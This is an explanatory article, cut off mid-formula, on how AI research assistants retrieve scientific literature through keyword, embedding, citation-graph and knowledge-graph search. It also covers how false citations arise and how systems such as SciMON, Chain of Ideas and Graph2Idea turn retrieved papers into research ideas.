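# Literature search in AI research assistants: grounding research ideas and preventing false citations

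## How does a research assistant search the literature?

An AI research assistant is a program that helps scientists with tasks such as finding papers, extracting data or drafting text. Most run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict how text continues. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses "assistant" for systems that work under close human direction, and "AI Scientist" for systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their conclusions with some autonomy. Both have to search the scientific literature, and they use much the same techniques.

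An assistant searches the literature to find material for new research ideas, to check whether somebody has already published an idea, and to find sources to cite. Why it needs to search is not obvious, since the model's training text included many scientific papers.

### Memory and lookup

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Researchers call the knowledge stored in these numbers parametric memory, and the model relies on it whenever it states facts without outside help. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual test, a closed-book exam in which the model is asked for facts without access to any external source.

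When somebody asks for the standard reference on a subject, a language model composes the title, authors and year one likely fragment of text at a time, as it does any other sentence, because its parameters contain no list of papers. This tends to work well for famous papers that thousands of documents mention, and less well for most papers, which only a handful mention. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) attributes the problem more to recall than to storage. It reports that strong models have stored nearly all the facts in its test, but often fail to recall the rare ones or to answer questions that reverse the order in which the training text states a fact.

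The model has also seen nothing published after its training ended, so it can't check from memory whether an idea is new. A preprint from last month may already contain it. Facts recalled from memory also can't be traced to a source. Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, do not count a chatbot's reference list as retrieval if it was written from memory.

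An assistant that can search still relies on the model's parametric memory to guess search terms, such as the words a materials scientist would use for "the battery makes a noise".

### From a question to a cited answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model consult documents as it writes. If a scientist asks an assistant, "Can sound warn that a lithium battery is about to fail?", a program fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers.

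The model first writes search queries, because a question phrased for a person rarely suits a database. The system in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) splits the question into concepts and date limits, then writes a separate query in the syntax of each of seven sources, including PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov. *ScholarQuest* (2026) rewrites one question several ways, emphasizing the method, the task, a broader topic, a narrower topic, or the field's own terminology. For the battery question, that might give "acoustic emission lithium-ion", "battery failure prediction" and "condition monitoring of electrochemical cells". *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) has its model add concrete terms but forbids it to introduce a solution. This restriction is sensible, since a query containing a guessed answer will mostly return papers about that guess.

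Next the program sends the queries to one or more bibliographic databases, which are catalogues of scholarly works. The model writes each request, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. Ai2, the research institute behind the Semantic Scholar database, lets assistants look up a paper by its identifier, list the papers that cite it, search by keyword, title or author, or fetch the passages of about 500 words that best match a query. An assistant that searches several databases gets many papers more than once. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) merges the copies by DOI, the permanent identifier that most publishers assign to an article.

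Databases search quickly but rank roughly, so the third step is to rerank the candidates with a slower, more careful method. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, group reranking methods by how many documents the ranking program considers at once. A point-wise method scores each document alone against the query. A pair-wise method compares documents two at a time for relevance and builds the order from the results, often repeating each comparison with the order swapped because models can favour whichever document comes first. A list-wise method has the model order the whole list. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, describe a more elaborate method in which a model writes arguments for and against including a paper before scoring it from 0 to 100.

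The model then reads what remains, usually titles and abstracts but sometimes passages or whole papers. Shi and colleagues stress that irrelevant or misleading documents can lead a model to a wrong answer it would otherwise have avoided, so many systems select or compress the text before the model sees it. However, an assistant that reads only abstracts will miss caveats that appear only in the body of the paper.

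Last, the model writes its answer and attaches citations, and it can introduce errors here even if every earlier step went perfectly. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that connecting a model to a database does not by itself prevent invented references, because the model may garble a correct record while processing the search results.

The simplest form of RAG runs these steps once, in a fixed order. More recent systems repeat them. For example, a model that searched for "sound" may find that the papers use the term "acoustic emission" and search again with that term. Some systems also let the model decide when to rely on its own memory and when to search. Deep research agents take this furthest, running many rounds of search before they write a report.

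### What a database holds, and two ways to match it

One example is OpenAlex, a large open database with detailed documentation. According to OpenAlex's *Attributes*, the record for a work includes identifiers, title, authors and their institutions, publication date, type of work, topics, a citation count, the list of works it cites, up to ten works close to it in meaning, and a flag for retraction. The record often lacks an abstract. Over 60 per cent of works from 2022 have one, compared with about 45 per cent of works from before 2000. Full text is rarer still, as OpenAlex has a downloadable PDF for a little over 60 million of its roughly 465 million works.

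Keyword search looks for the query's words in those records. OpenAlex's *Search* describes a typical engine, which strips endings so that "possums" also finds "possum", drops words like "the", and requires every remaining word to appear unless the query says otherwise. Quotation marks restrict the search to an exact phrase. The engine then ranks the matches by how well the text fits the query. Citations can raise a paper's score by at most half, so that a paper cannot outrank a close match through citations alone. Classic ranking formulas for keyword search also give rare words more weight, so "delithiation" counts for more than "results".

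Keyword search matches words literally, which is both a strength and a weakness. A search for "sound battery failure" returns papers that contain those words but can miss one on "acoustic emission from degrading cells". Databases reduce this problem with tags. In OpenAlex, a search for "remote work" also finds papers that use the word "telework" if they have the right tag.

Embedding search compares meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with similar meaning get similar vectors. OpenAlex's *Semantic Search* does this for the title and abstract of every work, with 1,024 numbers each, then does the same for the query and returns the nearest works. "Near" means a high cosine similarity, which for two vectors *u* and *v* is

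$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

A research assistant can search by converting the query and each paper's text into lists of numbers, then scoring each pair by the cosine of the angle between them. With two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. This way, a search for work on predicting drug toxicity from molecular structure finds papers on "QSAR", the chemists' abbreviation for this kind of modelling, although the query doesn't contain the term.

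Embedding search can miss details that matter to the scientist, because a single vector represents the whole abstract. It also returns the nearest papers even when none are relevant, so the assistant must judge whether any of the results are useful. OpenAlex's embedding search returns at most 50 works per query, which is enough to get an overview of a topic but is weak evidence that no earlier paper exists.

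### Structured retrieval

Keyword and embedding search both ask how much a paper's text resembles the query. Structured retrieval also uses explicit fields and relations.

Searching by fields and identifiers is the simplest method. An assistant can ask for randomised controlled trials since 2020 and exclude retracted papers, which similarity search cannot do reliably. It can also look up a DOI to check whether a record exists. To judge whether an idea was new in March, an assistant should ignore everything that appeared in April or later, and Ai2's passage search accepts a cut-off date that could be used for this.

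The citation graph is the network of papers and the references between them. From any paper, an assistant can move backward to the works it cites or forward to the works that cite it. Vu, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reconnecting Fragmented Citation Networks with Semantic Augmentation* that these links are useful because each reflects an expert's judgment that the earlier work was relevant, regardless of its wording. Sahu and colleagues start from search results and expand breadth-first, collecting all the references of the starting papers, then all the references of those, up to a set depth and number of papers. Limits are needed because the number of papers grows quickly. With 14 references per paper, an average Vu and colleagues cite for a large citation database, 20 starting papers lead to 280 and then to 3,920, minus some overlap. *ScholarQuest* therefore takes the second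 step only from its most promising papers, and *SurveyAgent-HKA* adds a paper only if at least two of those already found cite it.

Citation graphs are incomplete. OpenAlex's *Citations* explains that the database creates links by matching each entry in a reference list to a work it already holds, first by DOI and otherwise by less reliable details. If the cited work is missing from the database, no link is created. Many publisher records also arrive without a reference list. A paper can therefore look isolated in the graph even when it cites other papers or is cited by them.

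A knowledge graph stores statements instead of papers. Each statement is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (transformer, improves, accuracy), an example from *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026). The system in that paper finds the verbs in an abstract, locates the subject and object of each, and adds the resulting triples to the graph. Newer systems have a language model write the triples directly. Restricting the model to a fixed list of relations makes the output more precise, but the builders have to think of every relation beforehand. Either way, somebody has to check the output, as *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025) points out after noting poor extraction from cybersecurity papers.

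An assistant queries a knowledge graph in a formal language such as SPARQL or Cypher. The model translates the user's question into a query, which describes a pattern with blanks to fill. Adamidi and colleagues describe a system that turns a question into a SPARQL query against DBLP, a graph of computer science publications, before it answers, so that titles and authors come from the graph rather than the model's memory.

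### One question, three searches

Here is the battery question again, with a tiny invented library of five works. The citation search starts from the first of them.

| Invented work | Text similarity | Citation links | Triples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Listening for Failure in Lithium Batteries* | found | starting point | missed |
| *Transient Elastic Waves during Delithiation of Layered Oxides* | missed | found | found |
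| *Particle Cracking and Capacity Loss under Fast Charging* | far down the list | missed | found |
| *Cabin Noise in Battery-Electric Cars* | returned, irrelevant | not returned | not returned |
| *Handbook of Regression* | not returned | returned, irrelevant | not returned |

For a question about sound and ageing batteries, a text similarity search immediately finds the obvious paper. It also returns an irrelevant paper about noisy cars because the wording is similar. It misses a relevant paper on elastic waves because the title doesn't resemble the question, even though an elastic wave in a solid is sound. It does return the paper on cracking, but among hundreds of others about ageing batteries.

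The assistant finds the elastic waves paper in the reference list of *Listening for Failure*, which also includes the regression handbook used for that paper's statistics. It cannot find the cracking paper by following citations, because the cracking paper's database record has no references and neither of the other battery papers cites it.

The knowledge graph holds two triples from different papers: (particle cracking, emits, elastic waves) and (particle cracking, causes, capacity loss). The assistant searches for anything that emits elastic waves and causes capacity loss, and the graph returns "particle cracking" with both sources. No paper in the library states this possible answer to the scientist's question. Don Swanson made a similar connection by hand in 1986 when, as King recounts, he linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome through separate literatures on blood viscosity. But the triple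 search depends on the graph treating "sound" and "elastic waves" as one concept, and it missed *Listening for Failure* because the extraction program got nothing usable from the abstract. The triples also omit that the cracking paper was only about fast charging.

In practice, systems combine these searches, usually using text search to find the starting papers and the citation graph to find the rest. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) then filters the results, keeping papers whose titles and abstracts are similar enough to those of the starting papers and having a model remove the irrelevant ones. A strict similarity filter could remove the elastic waves paper for the same reason text search missed it.

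### What the search is for

The three jobs of search make different demands, and a search that is good for one can be poor for another.

Papers used to develop ideas need to be useful as well as on the right topic. *ScholarCatalyst* tells its ranking model to favour papers whose contribution would change how a researcher approaches the question, and to mark down those that only share its subject. A poor search can lead to an idea based on a false premise. For example, an assistant that never found the cracking paper might propose a warning device based on the mistaken assumption that gas bubbles make the sound.

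The novelty check tests whether the idea's central contribution has already been published. Missing one paper is enough to let through a redundant idea, such as a proposal to put microphones on batteries, which *Listening for Failure* has already done. The opposite mistake, a false alarm, is rejecting a new idea because an earlier paper looks like it. *Idea2Prior* (2026) guards against this by scoring each candidate paper against the complete idea. In its example, the idea uses a graph to connect a few labelled images, and a paper on scheduling power-grid maintenance by graph optimisation scores 0 because the two share only the word "graph". A citation link alone does not count as relevance either.

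A citation needs a real source that supports a particular sentence. Without one, the citation is false, and it can be false in three quite different ways.

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist, but it is seldom pure invention. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) calls references "chimeric" when their parts are plausible, and partly real, but together describe no publication. One that İlter found cites a paper called "ContrastiveMix" on spoken language understanding, by Lin, Chen and Liu. The real ContrastiveMix paper is by Do, Lee and Hwang and is about information retrieval across languages.

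A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets some details wrong. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the types of error: a technical term swapped in the title, authors added or dropped, the wrong journal or year, or a DOI that belongs to something else. The difference between corruption and fabrication is not always clear. İlter also found an entry with the correct preprint identifier of a real paper, Self-Refine, but with an invented author list and a longer title, and he classed it as fabricated. *CiteAudit* labels a reference "fake" whenever any field fails its matching rules, even if the work exists. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) likewise uses "citation hallucination" for both invented references and damaged details. Two studies can therefore count the same reference list correctly and still report very different rates of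 "hallucinated" citations.

An unsupported citation refers to a real source and gives its bibliographic details correctly, but the source does not support the claim. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort these citations into nine types. Some can be found by carefully comparing the two texts, such as when the citing sentence reverses a finding or changes 30 per cent of patients to 50 per cent. Others require understanding the texts, such as when a finding about Twitter is presented as a finding about all social media, or when the source supports half of the sentence and does not address the rest.

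A database lookup can catch many fabricated and corrupted references, but it can't detect when a real paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) therefore checks first whether the cited work exists, and then whether it supports the claim. The second check requires a person or machine to read the source.

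## How is retrieved literature turned into research ideas?

A system that generates research ideas gives its language model only a few of the papers a search returns. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) chose eight papers at a time from a pool of 24,836 and found that the rule for choosing them affected the variety of the ideas more than their average quality.

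Any rule for choosing papers rests on an assumption about where ideas come from. Many of the rules in use today go back to four systems from 2023 and 2024. Those systems ran on models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so their scores are out of date.

### Similar papers and influential papers

The simplest rule is to pick the papers whose text is closest to the topic, on the assumption that similar papers contain useful material for new ideas. A more precise version compares problems instead of topics. *SciMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2023) separated the sentences that describe a problem from those that propose a solution in 67,408 papers on language processing. When a user enters a new problem, the system finds the most similar old problems and gives the model the key term from each solution. For the question of how language models could keep acquiring knowledge, it found an older paper on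 giving them structured knowledge and gave the model the phrase "linked knowledge graph" as inspiration.

Similarity can also bring together papers whose ideas don't combine usefully. *Chain of Ideas* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that read many retrieved papers and proposed building part of GraphGPT into Graph of Thoughts. Both names contain "graph", but GraphGPT involves retraining a model to work with graph data, while Graph of Thoughts is only a way of prompting one.

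Another rule favours influential papers, on the assumption that work many people are building on will lead to more new ideas. *ResearchAgent* (Baek, Jauhar and colleagues, 2024) started each idea from a single "core paper" that had gathered more than 20 citations soon after publication. The ideas scored higher when the core paper had more citations, but GPT-4 both wrote and scored them.

Citation counts can't show which of last month's papers will be influential. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict a paper's later influence from its title, abstract and date. It measures influence with PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves well cited. The system pairs an old paper from the top 1 per cent of its field with a 2026 paper that the network places in the top 5 per cent. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, merges the two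 into a new title and abstract. After 32 attempts, the network selects the most promising result.

Li and Jacobson had GPT-5.4 judge 300 trials. It preferred these ideas to ideas from a randomly chosen new paper by 48 per cent to 36, with the rest tied. That comparison overstates the benefit of choosing the paper, because the random version made one attempt instead of 32. In another version, Haiku itself chose the recent papers and the winning attempt, and the judge preferred the resulting ideas to the citation predictor's by 62 per cent to 22. The predictor improved the ideas' significance and clarity but not their novelty. Li and Jacobson point out that a language model judge may favour the same ideas as a language model selector, so the result is weak evidence of which ideas would attract citations.

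### Concepts and papers from further away

Choosing papers by similarity or influence tends to keep the model inside one line of research, so ResearchAgent, built by Baek and colleagues, adds concepts from outside it. The system collects papers linked to the core paper by citation and keeps those with the most similar abstracts. It then consults a store of entities, which are named things or concepts such as "CRISPR" or "database". The store was built by counting which entities occur together in the titles and abstracts of 50,091 papers.

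Suppose the papers at hand mention the entities $e_1, \dots, e_n$. The system scores every other entity $e$ by

$$P(e)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(e_j \mid e)$$

The system scores each candidate entity by multiplying how common it is by how often it occurs alongside each of the entities already in the papers. In an example with invented numbers, the papers are about fruit flies and genetic variation. "CRISPR" accounts for 2 per cent of mentions in the store, and appears with "fruit fly" 10 per cent of the time and "genetic variation" 20 per cent of the time, so it scores 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0004. "Protein" accounts for 10 per cent of mentions but appears with the two terms only 2 and 5 per cent of the time, so it scores 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001, and the system suggests CRISPR.

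The assumption here is that ideas come from importing a concept that neighbouring work uses and this line of work does not. Baek and colleagues tested it by removing parts of the system's input or replacing them with random material. The research problems that the full system proposed scored 4.52 out of 5 on average. The score was 4.35 without the entities and 4.41 with randomly chosen ones. It was 4.26 without the references and 4.35 with random ones. About a third of the benefit of both entities and references therefore came from giving the model any extra material, relevant or not.

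*SciPIP* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses both entities and co-citation to find more papers. Two papers are co-cited when a later paper cites both. The assumption is that researchers who cite both have noticed a connection that neither paper mentions.

SciPIP searches 78,571 AI papers, each of which GPT-4o has condensed into keywords, background, ideas, methods and references. It starts with the five papers whose background is closest to the user's. It gathers their keywords, adds other keywords that appear alongside them, and brings in papers that share any of these. For each paper found, it then adds the one that other authors most often cite together with it. This can produce hundreds of papers, so the system groups those with similar ideas and takes an equal number from each group, ten in all. Co-citation helps little with new papers, because it depends on later papers citing them.

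SciPIP also has the model brainstorm without any papers, then merges those ideas with the ones drawn from retrieved papers. Twelve researchers rated the ideas from 0 to 5. In language processing, 26 per cent of the brainstormed ideas scored at least 4 for novelty, compared with 22 per cent of the ideas from retrieved papers. For feasibility, the figures were 24 per cent for brainstormed ideas and 35 per cent for ideas from retrieved papers. The merged ideas did slightly better than either group on both measures.

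Later systems let the model explore such a network as it writes. The network in *Deep Ideation* (2025) links keywords that occur in the same papers. The model studies the relations around its current keywords, chooses another keyword, revises the idea, and repeats the process. It can consult a record of earlier versions as it does so. The choice of literature therefore depends partly on the idea being developed.

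### Following a line of work

None of these rules shows the model which papers built on which. Li, Xu and colleagues designed Chain of Ideas to supply that history. Their system finds one paper on the topic, the anchor, and extends a chain from it to earlier and later papers.

To go forward, the system looks up the papers that cite the anchor, picks the one closest to the topic and the anchor's abstract, and repeats from there. To go backward, a model reads the full paper and picks the reference that the paper builds on most directly. The backward search ends early if it reaches a paper with over 1,000 citations, which the designers treat as a natural starting point for the line of research. In their example, the anchor is Tree of Thoughts, a method that has a model explore several lines of reasoning. The backward search leads to self-consistency, which samples several answers and keeps the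 most common one, and chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its steps. The forward search leads to Graph of Thoughts, which lets lines of reasoning merge.

The system builds three chains of up to five papers for each topic. For each chain, the model describes what changed from one paper to the next, predicts a future trend, and writes an idea that fits the prediction. A second model compares the idea with published work and can send it back for another attempt. This method assumes that a field's direction can be extrapolated, so it presumably works better for ideas that continue a trend than for ideas that break with one.

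GPT-4o rated the model's ideas worse when the designers replaced the chain of papers with ordinary search results. The version without a chain scored 42.4 points against the full system, where 50 would have been a draw. Chains of three papers did much better than five unordered papers, and the gains from longer chains levelled off at five. But the search results differed from the chain in both the papers included and their arrangement, so the test does not show which difference mattered.

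In *Graphs of Research*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of training from the effect of labelling how papers are connected. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 498 machine learning papers. For each paper, the model was given 12 to 30 earlier papers, drawn from the paper's references and their references, and learned to produce the paper's idea. The input listed the earlier papers by date, with labels showing which built on which and where the later paper cited them. They trained a second model on the same papers without the labels. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training itself, and the labels helped only on significance and clarity.

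They also gave the labelled input to an untrained GPT-4o. Its ideas scored slightly higher than those from Chain of Ideas (10.3 points to 9.7), but lower (9.1 to 10.9) than those from a system by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto that retrieves papers as a plain list, writes many ideas and ranks them.

Another reason to be careful with results of this kind is that Gao and colleagues start from the reference list of the paper whose idea the model must produce. Someone who already had the idea compiled that list, and a researcher starting a project has no equivalent. An optional source of inspirations in SciMON has the same problem, and Wang, Downey and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the user can already name the relevant papers.

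### Comparing a draft with earlier work

SciMON's more influential contribution was to search again after the model drafts an idea. The system uses the draft as a query and retrieves the 20 most similar ideas from earlier papers. It shows the model any that have a cosine similarity of 0.6 or more to the draft and tells it to propose something significantly different. It repeats this until every retrieved idea falls below the threshold.

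This approach uses the retrieved literature to identify what to avoid, and treats novelty as difference from earlier work. Human raters found that the first revision made 56 per cent of the ideas more novel. A second revision did the same for 58 per cent of the ideas that still needed one.

The ideas became more novel in a less encouraging way, often by adding terminology. Each revised idea contained about 23 new terms on average, and the model often used fashionable combinations such as "Dynamic Syntax-Aware Graph Fusion Networks". After two rounds of revision, an idea for dividing up live speech with a model that predicts pauses had become "Adaptive Speech Unit Boundary Detection", with attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning added. Adding words lowers a text's similarity to earlier work whether or not the underlying idea has changed. In a separate comparison, raters judged the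 idea in the published paper to be significantly more novel and technically deeper in 85 per cent of cases. The 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the generated ideas, so the size of that gap is out of date, but extra words can satisfy a similarity threshold as easily now as they could then.

Resemblance to earlier work is only one reason to take a draft back to the literature. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) reconstructed eight research projects from what the researchers had written or confirmed about them. In each project, a specific result or paper prompted the decisive change, which affected one part of the idea.

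One of the projects was about generating text from tables with only a few hundred training examples. The team began with a pointer-generator network, which switches between composing a word and copying one from the input. Their first experiment showed that the network learned to copy from few examples but not to write fluently, so they searched for "few-shot language modeling" and replaced the half of the network that composes words with a pretrained language model. No rule for choosing papers at the outset could have predicted that the composing half would be the weak one.

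By late 2025, several research agents were using experimental results to produce their next round of ideas. But Li and Chen compared 35 agents and found none that recorded each change to an idea together with the evidence and reasoning behind it.

### Graph2Idea

In most of these systems the model receives its papers as flat text, meaning titles, abstracts or summaries one after another. It has to work out for itself how one paper's method might bear on another's problem. Li, Tu and Han (2026), in *Graph2Idea*, try to do part of that work beforehand by turning the papers into a knowledge graph. Their system takes the title and abstract of an existing paper, the target, and generates new ideas from it in six steps:

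1. A language model writes a profile of the target paper, with its purpose, its mechanism, a summary of its method and some keywords.
2. The model writes search queries about the problem, the mechanism, related methods and areas from which a method might transfer.
3. The model ranks the results and keeps 12 base papers. The system adds three references from each, which makes up to 48 papers.
4. The model extracts triples from each title and abstract. It may use only relations from a fixed list, such as "addresses", "uses", "improves", "evaluated on" and "limited by". The system merges duplicates and records which paper each triple came from.
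5. The system selects up to four small parts of the graph, or contexts, of at most 40 triples each. It starts each context from triples that closely match the target profile and adds others that connect to them.
6. The model reads each context under four different instructions, such as to transfer a mechanism or to rearrange components. For each instruction it first proposes two research directions, then writes one idea per direction.

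Combining four contexts, four instructions and two directions gives up to 32 ideas for each target paper. Every finished idea includes a problem, a motivation, a method, an experiment and the triples it draws on.

Triples from abstracts tend to be sparse and poorly connected, so the fifth step also uses weaker links, such as a shared year, venue or search query, to find related triples. The system leaves these links out of the model's input, since two findings from the same year may have little else in common.

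Consider how this would work if the target were *Listening for Failure in Lithium Batteries*, from the invented library above, and if the model managed this time to extract two triples from its abstract: (acoustic battery monitoring, uses, contact microphones) and (acoustic battery monitoring, limited by, background noise). The search also finds an invented paper about water pipes, with this abstract:

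> Contact microphones can find leaks in buried water mains, but background noise often hides the sound. We place two microphones 100 metres apart on a pipe and compare when each sound reaches them, which shows whether it started between them. On 40 kilometres of city pipe, this halved the number of unnecessary digs.

The model might extract the following triples from it:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
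| --- | --- | --- |
| leak detection | uses | contact microphones |
| arrival-time comparison | addresses | background noise |
| arrival-time comparison | improves | leak detection |
| arrival-time comparison | evaluated on | buried water mains |

The term "background noise" now links the two papers, because it names a problem that limits one method and that the other addresses. Instructed to transfer a mechanism, the model first proposes a direction, which is to keep the microphones on the battery and borrow the comparison of arrival times. It then writes the idea that a microphone at each end of a car's battery pack would let the monitor ignore any sound that starts outside the pack, such as road noise. To test this, a researcher could run cells to failure on a vibrating table and compare one microphone with two.

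This is a sensible idea, and the four triples are much shorter than the abstract. But they leave out the 100 metres, because none of the relations can record a distance. In a battery pack one metre long, the differences in arrival time would be about a hundred times smaller if sound travelled at a similar speed, and the equipment might not be able to measure them. A model could have noticed this from the abstract, but not from the triples alone.

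### Does the graph do better than flat text?

Li and colleagues tested Graph2Idea on 40 target papers from a 2024 conference on language processing. For novelty, a model searched for related work, kept the ten most relevant papers and decided whether they already covered the idea. The score is the share of ideas it judged new. For quality and feasibility, a model compared ideas in pairs over several rounds, and the score is the share of ideas that won at least five comparisons.

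The strongest of four rival systems was AI-Researcher, the same retrieve-and-rank system by Si, Yang and Hashimoto that beat GPT-4o's graph prompt in the test by Gao and colleagues. Graph2Idea did better on all three measures. Rival systems differ from it in their whole design, though, including how they search and how they prompt the model, so the lead alone cannot show that the graph was responsible. More useful is a comparison with versions of Graph2Idea that each lack one part:

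| System | Novelty | Quality | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Researcher | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Graph2Idea without planned directions | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Graph2Idea with one general instruction and no directions | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Graph2Idea with flat text in place of the graph | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Graph2Idea, complete | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Given the same papers as flat text instead of a graph, Graph2Idea still beats AI-Researcher by 0.05 on novelty. The graph adds only 0.02 on novelty and 0.01 on quality and feasibility. Planning a direction before writing improves novelty more than the graph does.

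A gain of 0.02 could easily be chance. Forty papers with at most 32 ideas each give at most 1,280 ideas per version. For two shares near one half, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{1280}} \approx 0.02$$

which is as large as the gain itself. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because ideas that start from the same paper are not independent of each other.

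DeepSeek-v4-flash both wrote and scored Graph2Idea's ideas. A model may favour its own way of writing, or miss the same earlier work when it judges as when it writes. This matters less for the comparison with flat text, where one model wrote both sets of ideas, than for whether the ideas are new, as one published example suggests. With the SciMON paper as its target, Graph2Idea proposed replacing SciMON's search for inspirations with one that follows longer paths through a graph. The evaluator accepted this as novel, but SciMON already takes some inspirations from the direct neighbours of a term in a knowledge graph, and Li and colleagues concede that the proposal resembles Graph2Idea's own approach.

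Knowledge graphs helped more in other experiments, but not always for the same reason. In *MotivGraph-SoIQ* (2025), replacing the system's knowledge graph with the raw source text lowered novelty by 0.39 points and the score for experiments by 0.28. Replacing it with a graph in the style of SciPIP lowered novelty by 0.26, so a graph helped little without the right content. Removing the dialogue in which a second model questions the draft lowered novelty by 0.86 points, more than either replacement.

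*Caesar* (2026) describes a system that explores the web to answer open-ended questions, and does not generate research ideas from papers. Its results became much worse when flat search results replaced its graph, but that graph also guides where the system looks next. Cutting the exploration from 1,000 steps to 250 worsened the results even more. A graph that leads a system to different sources may well help more than one that rearranges sources it already has.

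In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model relies on the relations in a literature graph when it develops ideas. Their system, the Creative AI Researcher, builds a graph from the full text of up to 20 papers, and its model develops an idea by adding to the graph step by step. In one version, they shuffled the labels on the links, so that a method that "improves" a task might be "limited by" it instead. If the model relied on these relations, its ideas should have become worse.

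On a ten-point scale for novelty of method, the complete system scored 0.19 points higher than the shuffled version with one language model and 0.04 points lower with another. Neither difference was statistically significant. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the nine reduced versions differed significantly in novelty from the complete system. The shuffled graph still contained the same entities with the same descriptions, and the model may have used only these.

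The graph makes it easier to check where an idea came from. In Graph2Idea, a reader can follow each triple back to its paper. Yu and colleagues log every step their model takes, and each idea lists graph entries as its sources. In an audit of 1,600 ideas, they found all but one of the 16,820 listed entries in the logs. This confirms that the model had come across the material it listed, but not that the ideas depend on it.

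## Does literature retrieval make the ideas better or more varied?

Most tests of idea generators, including the test of Graph2Idea, compare one way of supplying literature with another. Testing whether literature helps at all requires running the same model on the same topic without papers. Wang and colleagues did this when they compared rules for choosing papers. They found that the papers changed which ideas a model proposed far more than how a judge rated each idea.

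### Ideas from one set of papers, and from ten

In the experiment, ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wrote 45,000 ideas on 15 machine learning topics. For each topic, each of five retrieval strategies picked ten sets of eight papers, and each model wrote five ideas from the titles and abstracts in each set. In the baseline, each model wrote 50 ideas per topic from the topic's name alone. Every idea came from a separate call, so the model had no access to its earlier ideas. The main results come from four models released in 2025. All the papers date from 2026, so they are unlikely to be in these models' training data.

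Wang and colleagues measured the variety of a group of ideas by averaging the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between the embeddings of every pair.

Measured variety depends heavily on which ideas are grouped together. Suppose a model writes two ideas from each of two paper sets, and that ideas from the same set are 0.25 apart while ideas from different sets are 0.45 apart. The average distance is 0.25 within a set, but about 0.38 when all four ideas are pooled, because two pairs are 0.25 apart and four are 0.45 apart. If ideas written without papers are 0.35 apart, retrieval has made the ideas less varied by the first measure and more varied by the second.

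Under all five strategies, ideas from a single paper set were 5.6 to 17.9 per cent less varied than the baseline. Across all 50 ideas on a topic, the ideas from four strategies were 10.2 to 18.1 per cent more varied than the baseline, while those from the strategy modelled on Chain of Ideas were 0.8 per cent less varied.

A model given eight papers keeps writing about those papers, and its ideas change when the papers do. The Chain of Ideas strategy kept retrieving similar papers, which gave the model little new to write about. The average distance between its ten sets of papers was 0.046, compared with 0.066 to 0.115 for the other strategies. More generally, the pooled ideas were more varied when the paper sets were further apart (a correlation of 0.50 after controlling for topic and strategy).

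The comparison favours retrieval in one respect. The baseline repeats one prompt 50 times, while the retrieval conditions use ten different prompts per strategy, and almost any change of prompt might spread the ideas out. Wang and colleagues did not test prompts with unrelated papers, or a baseline that names ten different subtopics. This is a real possibility, since random material somewhat improved Baek and colleagues' system. Embedding distance also depends on vocabulary, so an idea that borrows its papers' terms will look distinct even if its approach is familiar.

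Three commercial models mostly showed the same pattern. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the distance between ideas was 0.273 without papers, 0.215 to 0.230 with one paper set, and up to 0.342 when ideas were pooled. The distance for Claude Haiku 4.5 increased less, from 0.347 to 0.378 at best. Oddly, the strategy based on SciPIP did not increase the distance for any of the three, although it used the same paper sets that had increased it for the open models.

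Letting a model reason before it answers does not remove the effect. When the four 2026 open models reasoned first, ideas from one set were 17.1 to 24.5 per cent less varied than the baseline, and the pooled advantage of the four better strategies shrank to between 2.5 and 5.9 per cent.

### Which paper did the idea come from?

To see why ideas generated from the same papers resemble each other, Wang and colleagues tested how much each idea depended on its source papers. They removed one of the eight papers from the prompt and had the model predict the text of the finished idea again, word by word. If the predictions hardly changed, the idea did not depend on that paper.

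At each position *j* in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be a fragment of a word). Call these probabilities $\pi_j$ with all eight papers present and $\pi_j^{-k}$ with paper *k* removed. The score of paper *k* for one part of the idea, such as its motivation, is the average change over the set *T* of positions in that part:

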